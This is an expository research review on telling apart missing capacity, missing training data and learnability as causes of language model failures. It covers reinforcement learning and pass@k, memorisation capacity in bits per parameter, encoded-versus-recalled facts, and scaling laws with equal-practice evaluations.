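| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On this evidence, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it stopped solving a few others altogether. Consistent with this, the trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had missed.

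A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number without solving the problem. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's reasoning on school mathematics problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. Lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain the programming results.

Their claim that training narrows what a model can do is less well supported than the claim that it mostly adds reliability. Three of the six algorithms they compared raised pass@256 on new problems slightly above the base model's. The clear losses came later in training, in a single run.

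*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the main claim with a smaller test, using 29 school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got them wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training runs mainly made its answer format more stable, while longer ones also modestly improved its reasoning.

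How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is practically zero. Training that raises each step to 95% gives a success rate of 36%. Someone comparing pass@256 before and after training would conclude that the model had learned a new skill, even though the base model could already do every step some of the time.

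### New skills from old ones

The critics of Yue and colleagues think new skills come from combining old steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models predict the results of operations on strings of text. They found that a model that knows two operations separately can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other, and they count this as a new skill.

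*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* answers the pass@k argument more directly. It uses a transformer pretrained only on simple chains of symbol replacements, so the researchers knew everything the model had seen. After reinforcement learning with only right-or-wrong scores, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers also helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

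Pass@k can also hide what training changes. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Training helped models solve problems with more numbers, and with tree shapes absent from the training problems, which suggests that they were reusing the smaller calculations. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

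The effect also appears in larger models and more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% from ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 58.5% to 78.4%. These scores are average accuracy, so they do not show whether the base model would have solved the chains with enough attempts.

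Training a model on skills separately works less well than training it on them together. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained separately on two mathematical skills, often with over 69% accuracy on each, mostly failed when a problem required both. On problems that required a new kind of solution, accuracy usually stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

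In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning began. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps around at 11, and gave the numbers arbitrary names to limit how much knowledge of ordinary arithmetic would help. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to problems of two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of six to nine steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on these longer problems.

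| Method in the worked solutions | Find the result, before | Find the result, after | Find the start, before | Find the start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both, chosen at random | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

Reinforcement learning made the backward method far more reliable and taught the third model which method suited which problem, but no model discovered a method it had not seen. Practice on harder problems also mattered. When the reinforcement learning used only problems of two to five steps, the models that knew a single method got slightly worse at longer problems.

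A further test used problems with three to five parts, each requiring the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if the worked solutions had included two-part problems and not at all otherwise. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. They also point to *ProRL* (2025), in which much longer training on difficult problems appears to have produced new abilities.

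Their training may have made discovery unusually hard because it penalized moving too far from the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that such a penalty lowers pass@128. Even so, the results fit together fairly well if reinforcement learning can extend and combine methods that a model already uses at least occasionally, but seldom finds a wholly new one. If no attempt succeeds, none earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

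If reinforcement learning fixes a failure, the failure was not due to missing capacity. The fix also did not require anyone to supply worked solutions. But a better prompt would not necessarily have revealed the skill before training, because the model may have had only the parts of it.

### Giving every model the same practice

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already has, a base model should catch up with its tuned variants after a little practice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested this by giving every model the same practice before comparing scores, an approach known as train-before-test. Earlier versions fine-tuned the models on solved examples. Wang and Heckel use reinforcement learning in two stages:

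1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then practises on the benchmark questions without the answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer.

In the published results, models tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After the practice, the gap almost vanished, and the base model outperformed several of the tuned models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its tuned variant fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The tuned model's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8.

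The second stage trains the model on the test questions, but without an answer key. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the 500 problems and tested them on the other half, with almost the same results. The choice of the single solved question changed the score by less than a point, while scores after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved examples differed by over 16 points depending on the dataset they came from.

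On a test of diagnosis from patient records, the method also raised MedGemma-3-4B's score from 69.4% to 86%. The first stage was essential for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without it, the model learned to make its answers agree by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of them. Majority voting is unsuitable for programming because two correct programs may look quite different.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The practice may do more than that, since rewarding the most common answer also makes a model's reasoning more consistent, which is much the same sharpening that Yue and colleagues describe. But only one correct answer came from outside the model, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed. The size of the change is less certain because the scores before practice came from other papers, which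 may have used different settings.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept its lead after every model had practised. Its developers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a procedure called distillation. Yue and colleagues also found that this model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Distillation changed only the weights, so missing capacity was not why the base model failed on the additional problems the distilled model solved. A lack of suitable training material is the more likely cause, especially as training another Qwen model of the same size on 29 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning helped little.

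## Facts a model never saw, could not store or cannot recall

Facts are the simplest case for telling missing data from missing capacity. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out a multiplication problem it has never seen. If researchers invent the facts, they control how often a model sees each one and can calculate how many bits it takes to store them all.

### Bits per parameter

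In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The values were random, except that the employer determined the place of work. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, one person's details take about 47.6 bits to specify. Choosing N names from 160 million possible ones adds about log₂(160,000,000/N) bits per person, which is 7.3 bits for a million people.

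Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much of this a model had stored from its loss. Write P for the number of parameters, and L_name and L_details for the average loss in bits on a name and on one person's details. The amount stored per parameter is

R = N · [(log₂ 160,000,000 − L_name) + (47.6 − L_details)] / P

A perfect model would have L_details = 0 but L_name = log₂ N, because even a perfect model cannot predict which of the N people the next biography describes. The formula also counts partial knowledge. A model that knows only the month of a birthday has about 3.6 bits of knowledge about it.

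When each person appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The result was much the same for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through the data can include many appearances, or exposures, of the same fact in different words.

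They also checked that the models could use the facts they had stored. They fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the facts they had memorised. But in earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained on only one version of each biography could recite it but could answer almost none of the questions.

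A year later, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated model capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings using the trained model's predictions. As they added strings, this number rose and then levelled off, and they took its maximum as the model's capacity.

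The two figures differ partly because they count different things. Every bit of a random string counts towards the total, but a model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences and the list of universities, which the calculation leaves out. Morris and colleagues also repeated their data far more. A model with 6.9 million parameters fills up at about 36,000 strings, and their training schedule would repeat each of those more than 50,000 times. When they trained one model on 8 million strings, repeating each only about 250 times, it had memorised a little over half as much by the end of training. Neither paper measures how much each difference contributes. Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate from quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from losses and used quantization as a separate test. Rounding the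 weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits lost more than half of the stored knowledge.

Both figures are lower bounds, because training may miss weights that would store more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that short training and limited tuning have made such estimates too low. They searched for the best training settings, allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, and looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. The necessary width, the length of the vector that represents each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of bits in the weights must still grow at least in proportion to the number of facts, because random facts cannot be compressed. The parameter count used in this comparison leaves out the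 embedding table, which has a row of weights for every person, place or thing and grows with the dataset.

### Whether storage or exposure binds

A model with 100 million parameters, trained on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, can store about 100 million bits after 100 exposures to each person and 200 million after 1,000. The biographies of a million people contain 1,000,000 × (47.6 + 7.3), or about 55 million bits. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers.

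| People | Bits to store | After 100 exposures | After 1,000 exposures | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 55 million | Fits | Fits | Neither |
| 3 million | 160 million | Does not fit | Fits | Exposure |
| 5 million | 263 million | Does not fit | Does not fit | Storage |

With three million people, a model trained 100 times on each person's biography will miss over a third of the information, and training on each biography more times will fix this. With five million, the model needs more parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models got nearly everything right if they had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so five million people would require about 146 million parameters. If the model fails with only one million people, the cause is something else, perhaps the wording of the biographies or the training settings. These boundaries are approximate. At 3.6 bits per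 parameter, the information on even five million people would fit in the original model, so a tester should use a figure measured on similar data.

Other training text can greatly reduce how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, almost none of whom appeared more than once. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models had stored about a twentieth as much from them as they would have without the added text. At that rate, the model in the example would have room for only about 85,000 people. Most of the loss disappeared after 1,000 exposures. Marking every useful biography with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Filler that repeated the same thousand people caused no loss.

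Repeating a fact more often may not always be enough for a model to learn it. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), models learned almost nothing from biographies that made up too small a share of the training text, and training for longer barely helped. With the share fixed, accuracy stayed near zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60%. In such a mixture, either a larger model or a larger share of biographies can fix the failure. *Position* (2026), an essay on training dynamics, cites findings that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training and gradually forget early text that does not return. A model may therefore have had quite different chances of retaining two facts that appeared equally often.

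Almost none of the inputs to this calculation are known for a commercial model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, but real models also use their parameters for grammar, code and reasoning. Storage limits also apply to a model's facts as a whole, and any single fact takes little space (a birthday is about 16 bits). A full model can still learn a given fact after enough exposures, but it loses something else, so which facts it keeps depends largely on how often it saw them in training.

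Many real errors can therefore involve both storage and exposure. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Model size and the amount of literature on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. On a scale of 0 to 100, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 22 points within the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in literature raised it by about 8 points across families. The amount of literature is a crude measure of exposure, because a bigger literature contains more facts as well as more repetitions of each. Still, a model that invents references on an obscure topic might improve with either more parameters or more training data on that topic.

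### Encoded but not recalled

A model may also give a wrong answer even though it has stored the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these errors in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

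To find out whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the original text up to the bassist's name and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished last sentence with a question about the bassist. They then asked four questions without the passage, two for the bassist and two for the band. Each model responded to each prompt eight times, and another language model graded the answers. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the graded answers are right in at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known only if more than half are right for each of the four questions.

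Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without a chain of thought, or "thinking", so that models could not reason their way to the answer. They asked the other questions with and without thinking. The table shows the results for six models as percentages of facts.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly | Not encoded, but answered with thinking |
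|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, that share fell to 11–12%. Most of their errors on the benchmark were failures of recall.

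In the Gemma family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while the share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled rose. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to it. However, their figures suggest that recall also improved with scale, though it remained poor. The larger models had encoded far more facts, so they had more to fail on. As a share of encoded facts, failures even with thinking fell from about 90% at 1 billion parameters to 67%, 51% and 41% at the larger sizes.

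Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages, only slightly less than the 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. The well-known drop in accuracy on rare facts may therefore be partly a recall problem. Most models were also worse at naming the band when given the bassist than at naming the bassist when given the band. That difference shrank or reversed when they only had to choose among four options, so they could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

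Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning brings out simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. However, a model that invents related facts while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong. Models could also use this kind of reasoning better, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more.

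### Could the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test assumes that a model completes the passage from memory, but the model could instead be making a good guess from about a hundred words of context. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject guessable facts, but their instructions allowed some that are quite easy to guess. One example describes a stadium in Athens that, after a refurbishment, "hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the", and the answer is the first modern Olympics. Many people could complete that sentence without having read it before.

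Morris and colleagues found direct evidence that models can complete a passage from their training data without having memorized it. When they trained models on a large enough collection of text with no duplicates, the models could reproduce the continuations of some training passages, but they did equally well on passages they had never seen, so general knowledge of the language could explain all the successes.

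But guessing is a poor explanation for many of the Wikipedia facts. For example, nothing about a Scottish rock band suggests the name Bobby Paterson. The strongest models also still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues required at least 99% of the graded answers to be right. The smallest Gemma model completed few of the passages, so the context does not simply contain the answer, although a larger model is also better at guessing. Thinking helps more with encoded facts, but this doesn't settle whether the models guessed, because a fact that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to infer without one.

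The most direct control is to retrain the model without the passage and test whether it can still complete the text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes doing this for 50 phrases with a 124-million-parameter model, which took 50 additional training runs per random seed. Nobody could afford that for a frontier model. A cheaper control would be to test the model on facts from Wikipedia pages about events after its training cut-off. If it completed 5% of those, guessing would explain little of the 95–98%. If it completed 50%, the 95–98% figure would need a large correction.

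The size of the recall gap also depends on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at at least one of two tasks, both in the original direction, but it counts as known only if the model answers four out of four questions correctly, two of them in reverse. By these definitions, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts. Counting only the two questions in the original direction raises the figure to 83%, which halves the failure rate. Calderon and colleagues think that real knowledge should work in both directions, which is reasonable, but their encoding test doesn't check whether the model can complete a passage in reverse.

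Encoding is also a matter of degree. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues showed that models reproduce more memorised text when given a longer prompt. With 20 words of context instead of 100, fewer facts would probably count as encoded, and more errors would count as failures to encode a fact.

Models have not stored all facts, either. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models have very likely trained on it, and they warn that other material may give different results. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions that ranged from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with size across 93 open models, but even one with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Li's questions don't separate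 encoding from recall, but they show that saturation on famous subjects doesn't imply saturation on obscure ones.

Even when a model has clearly encoded a fact, its failure to recall it may come from its training data. For Allen-Zhu and Li's models, varied wording was enough to make memorised biographies usable, without any change in architecture. A "lost key" may therefore mean that the training data contained the fact too few times, or always in the same sentence. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same facts with the same number of exposures, one with a single wording and one with many. If only the second copy can answer questions about the facts, the first copy's data lacked variety.

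## What scaling trends can show

The tests so far take one model and change its prompt, its weights or its training data. Scaling studies compare many models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and look for a trend. Further tests are needed before concluding from scores that rise with size that the smaller models lacked parameters, or from flat scores that no model of this kind will succeed.

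### One term for parameters, one for data

A model's average loss falls so regularly as it grows that a short formula describes it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token on new text, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
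- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as N grows, and α determines how fast.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training text. It shrinks as D grows, at a rate that depends on β.

Researchers find A, B, E, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs. Comparing the sizes of the formula's two terms then seems to be a direct way to tell missing data from missing capacity.

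Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which made some of the published coefficients wrong. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured points in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This loss is in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the terms are:

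- Parameters: 482.01 / (10⁹)^0.3478 = 482.01 / 1,350 ≈ 0.357
- Data: 2085.43 / (2 × 10¹⁰)^0.3658 = 2085.43 / 5,863 ≈ 0.356
- Total: 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 ≈ 2.53

Doubling the parameters would lower this model's loss by about 0.077, and doubling the training text would lower it by about 0.080. The two reductions are nearly equal because the model has 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation under these coefficients.

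The total loss is more certain than how it divides among the terms. Hoffmann's original coefficients also give 2.53 for this model, but with a data term of 0.477, a third larger, and a lower E. Researchers can measure only the total loss of each training run, so shifting some of the loss from one term to another can leave the fit not much worse. If every run used 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise together, and their effects would be very hard to tell apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) therefore stresses the need for runs at different ratios.

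The effects of parameters and data on loss may not be additive. *Skaling* (2026) fits a law in which they interact. On one collection of training runs, this law cut prediction error by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for models trained on more data. If extra text helps a large model more than a small one, the loss due to data has no single value because it depends on the model's size.

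Poor tuning can also make small models look worse than they are. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many different training settings, such as learning rates. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256, they got an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, with 28.1% of the combinations coming close to the best result at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9% at 4 million. Someone who does the same small amount of tuning at every size will therefore underrate the small models and may mistake a learnability failure for a shortage of parameters.

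### An average says little about one task

The law describes loss averaged over all the tokens in a large body of text. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and mastering it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, the average falls by 0.00003 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart only to within about 0.01, so a model could gain or lose the whole skill without visibly changing the trend.

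"More data" in the law also means more of the same mixture, but a model can be trained on plenty of text overall and very little on the subject of a question. For Llama-3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the coefficients above give a parameter term of about 0.08 and a data term of about 0.03. This extrapolates well beyond the 500 billion tokens in the law's largest runs, but it suggests that the model was limited more by parameters than by data on average. Yet Llama-3 70B scored at chance on reflexive sentences that a transformer with 124 million parameters mostly got right after about 3,000 targeted examples.

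The terms also do not match the possible causes of failure one to one. Models in these studies usually see each token about once, so a larger D means more training steps as well as more material, and the data term covers both. If an architecture cannot predict certain tokens at any size, the resulting loss never shrinks, so it becomes part of E and cannot be distinguished from real unpredictability in the text. Latent capabilities do not appear in the formula because it describes how well a model predicts ordinary text, not how it responds to a request.

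### Reading the curve for a single task

A tester can plot accuracy on the failed task against model scale. These curves are much less regular than loss curves. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Each common curve shape has several possible causes.

| Accuracy as models grow | Possible causes | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | More parameters; more training text; many narrow skills that appear at different sizes | Vary size and text separately; plot subtasks |
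| Stays near chance, then rises suddenly | Small gains on every step of a long task; an unfamiliar answer format; training that finds the solution only in some runs; a real minimum size | Score each step; give all models equal practice; repeat training with other random seeds |
| Stays flat | No relevant text in any model's training data; an unfamiliar answer format; an architectural limit; all models still too small | Give practice or hints; add targeted text; test a larger model |
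| Falls | Stronger memory of a similar but different question; stronger reliance on a misleading pattern; larger versions that refuse or use another format | Reword the question; read the wrong answers; test still larger models |

Many studies plot performance against training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). This roughly equals 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so it combines model size and data in one number. All eight Pythia models were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, so a rise across that family comes from size, though larger models may also learn more from the same text. In the Qwen2 family, the model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the one with 7 billion on 7 trillion. A steady rise across several families therefore doesn't show whether parameters or data mattered.

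A larger model can do worse on a task because it has learned something too well. If one detail of a famous riddle is changed, a model that has memorized the original may give the original answer, and larger models memorize more. Some performance curves fall and then rise again at greater scale, so even a clear decline is poor evidence of a lasting limit.

### Why some skills appear suddenly

Sudden rises in performance attract the most attention because they make a new ability seem to come from nowhere. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), advocates of "emergence" think that reaching a specific scale unlocks a capability, while others explain these rises differently.

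One explanation is that the chances of getting each step right multiply together, as in the 20-step solution described earlier. On a ten-step task, when accuracy per step rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the final score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A score that counts only fully correct answers therefore stays low until late, even though the model is improving steadily.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind in 19 models. A line fitted to all but the top five models correctly predicted how those five would do on every intermediate step, but not on the last one. In one set of problems, the last step was a simple division, which is hardly a new ability. The paper hypothesizes that accumulated errors explain the pattern, which is plausible.

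Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued more generally that sudden rises come from the choice of score. If so, the rises should vanish under a score that gives partial credit, such as the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the rise on MMLU remained even with the Brier score. Coarse scoring therefore explains some sudden rises but not all of them.

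Random variation in training can also produce a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten versions of each Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. At the smallest sizes, some versions learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

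If at least one seed succeeded at a given size, models of that size have enough capacity for the task, so the other seeds failed because of learnability. With only one seed per size, the results could have suggested that the task requires a minimum model size.

The second version of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, differs from the first mainly in its training text, and its MMLU scores begin to rise earlier. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to better data and concludes that scale is not the only cause of new abilities.

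### Equal practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested another explanation, that some models had simply practised the kind of task in the test. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report that they included question-and-answer material in pretraining, or chose their training text by its effect on benchmark scores. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. To compare models at equal computation C, the researchers fitted

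accuracy = r + a · max(0, log C − c) + g · T

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which accuracy begins to rise, a is the slope after that, and T is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So g is the gain in accuracy of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens) for GSM8K. Afterward, newer and older models differed by only about half a point on each test, with the newer ones slightly behind on MMLU. Neither difference was statistically significant.

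Several checks support the explanation. When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, those models gained an advantage over their unpractised versions similar to the newer models' advantage, and further practice for both versions removed it. Tuning the learning rate to favour the newer models did not restore their lead on MMLU.

The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). In the usual format, the model is not shown a list of options, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer and older models did equally well in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the list from MMLU reduced the newer models' lead on that test from 7 points to less than one.

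These results suggest that the older models had as much of the knowledge in MMLU as newer ones trained with the same amount of computation, but were worse at answering multiple-choice questions. The clearest case is the Pythia models, which all scored at chance before practice, even at 12 billion parameters. A tester might have concluded that making them larger was pointless. After practice, they followed the same upward trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

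The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. Older models caught up with newer ones after practicing on 600,000 mathematics examples, with their architecture and size unchanged, so missing capacity did not cause the gap. But that much practice may have taught them the skill rather than just revealed it. Wang and Heckel's reinforcement-learning version of equal practice uses a single solved question, so the practice itself can teach less mathematics.

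Practice also changed where accuracy began to rise. The table shows this point for the older models, in units of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Practice examples | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 220 |
| 6,400 | 56 | – |
| 16,000 | 11 | 91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 | 42 |
| 320,000 | – | 13 |

On MMLU, the starting point fell by a factor of 23, from about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter one. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after practice on 64,000 examples. On GSM8K, the share explained rose from 52% to 86%.

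Most of the sudden rise thus disappeared across the range of models in the study, but models below a certain size still scored about as well as guessing, even after practice. So the original threshold was not the minimum size for the task, though a lower minimum may exist.

The same practice worked less well on harder tests. The newer models' advantage essentially disappeared on two of five further benchmarks and shrank on the other three. It remained significant on MMLU Pro and on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. One reason may be that MMLU Pro offers ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. A gap that remains after practice may therefore only mean that the practice was not similar enough to the test.

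### Do rankings agree after practice?

If unequal preparation distorts scores, different benchmarks should rank models more consistently after equal preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then ranked the models on each benchmark.

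Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. After practice, the average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the chance that two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of supposedly the same skill had disagreed a good deal before practice.

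A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after practice, up from 70% before. This factor rises with pretraining computation. Base models' ranking by loss on ordinary text before practice also predicted their ranking on the tests afterwards, with an average rank correlation (tau) of 0.78. So when a base model predicts ordinary text well but does badly on one benchmark, its developers can reasonably suspect that it lacked preparation for that benchmark.

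The choice of tests probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, for example when more than a fifth of the models did not improve. Those may be the tasks on which practice fails to make the models' results consistent. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies do not make it easy to fine-tune their models.

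### Predicting where a skill will appear

Fine-tuning on a task lets smaller models begin to succeed at it, and this shift can be used to make predictions about larger models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that still scored near chance, fine-tuned them, and used the results to predict when larger models would succeed with only a few-shot prompt.

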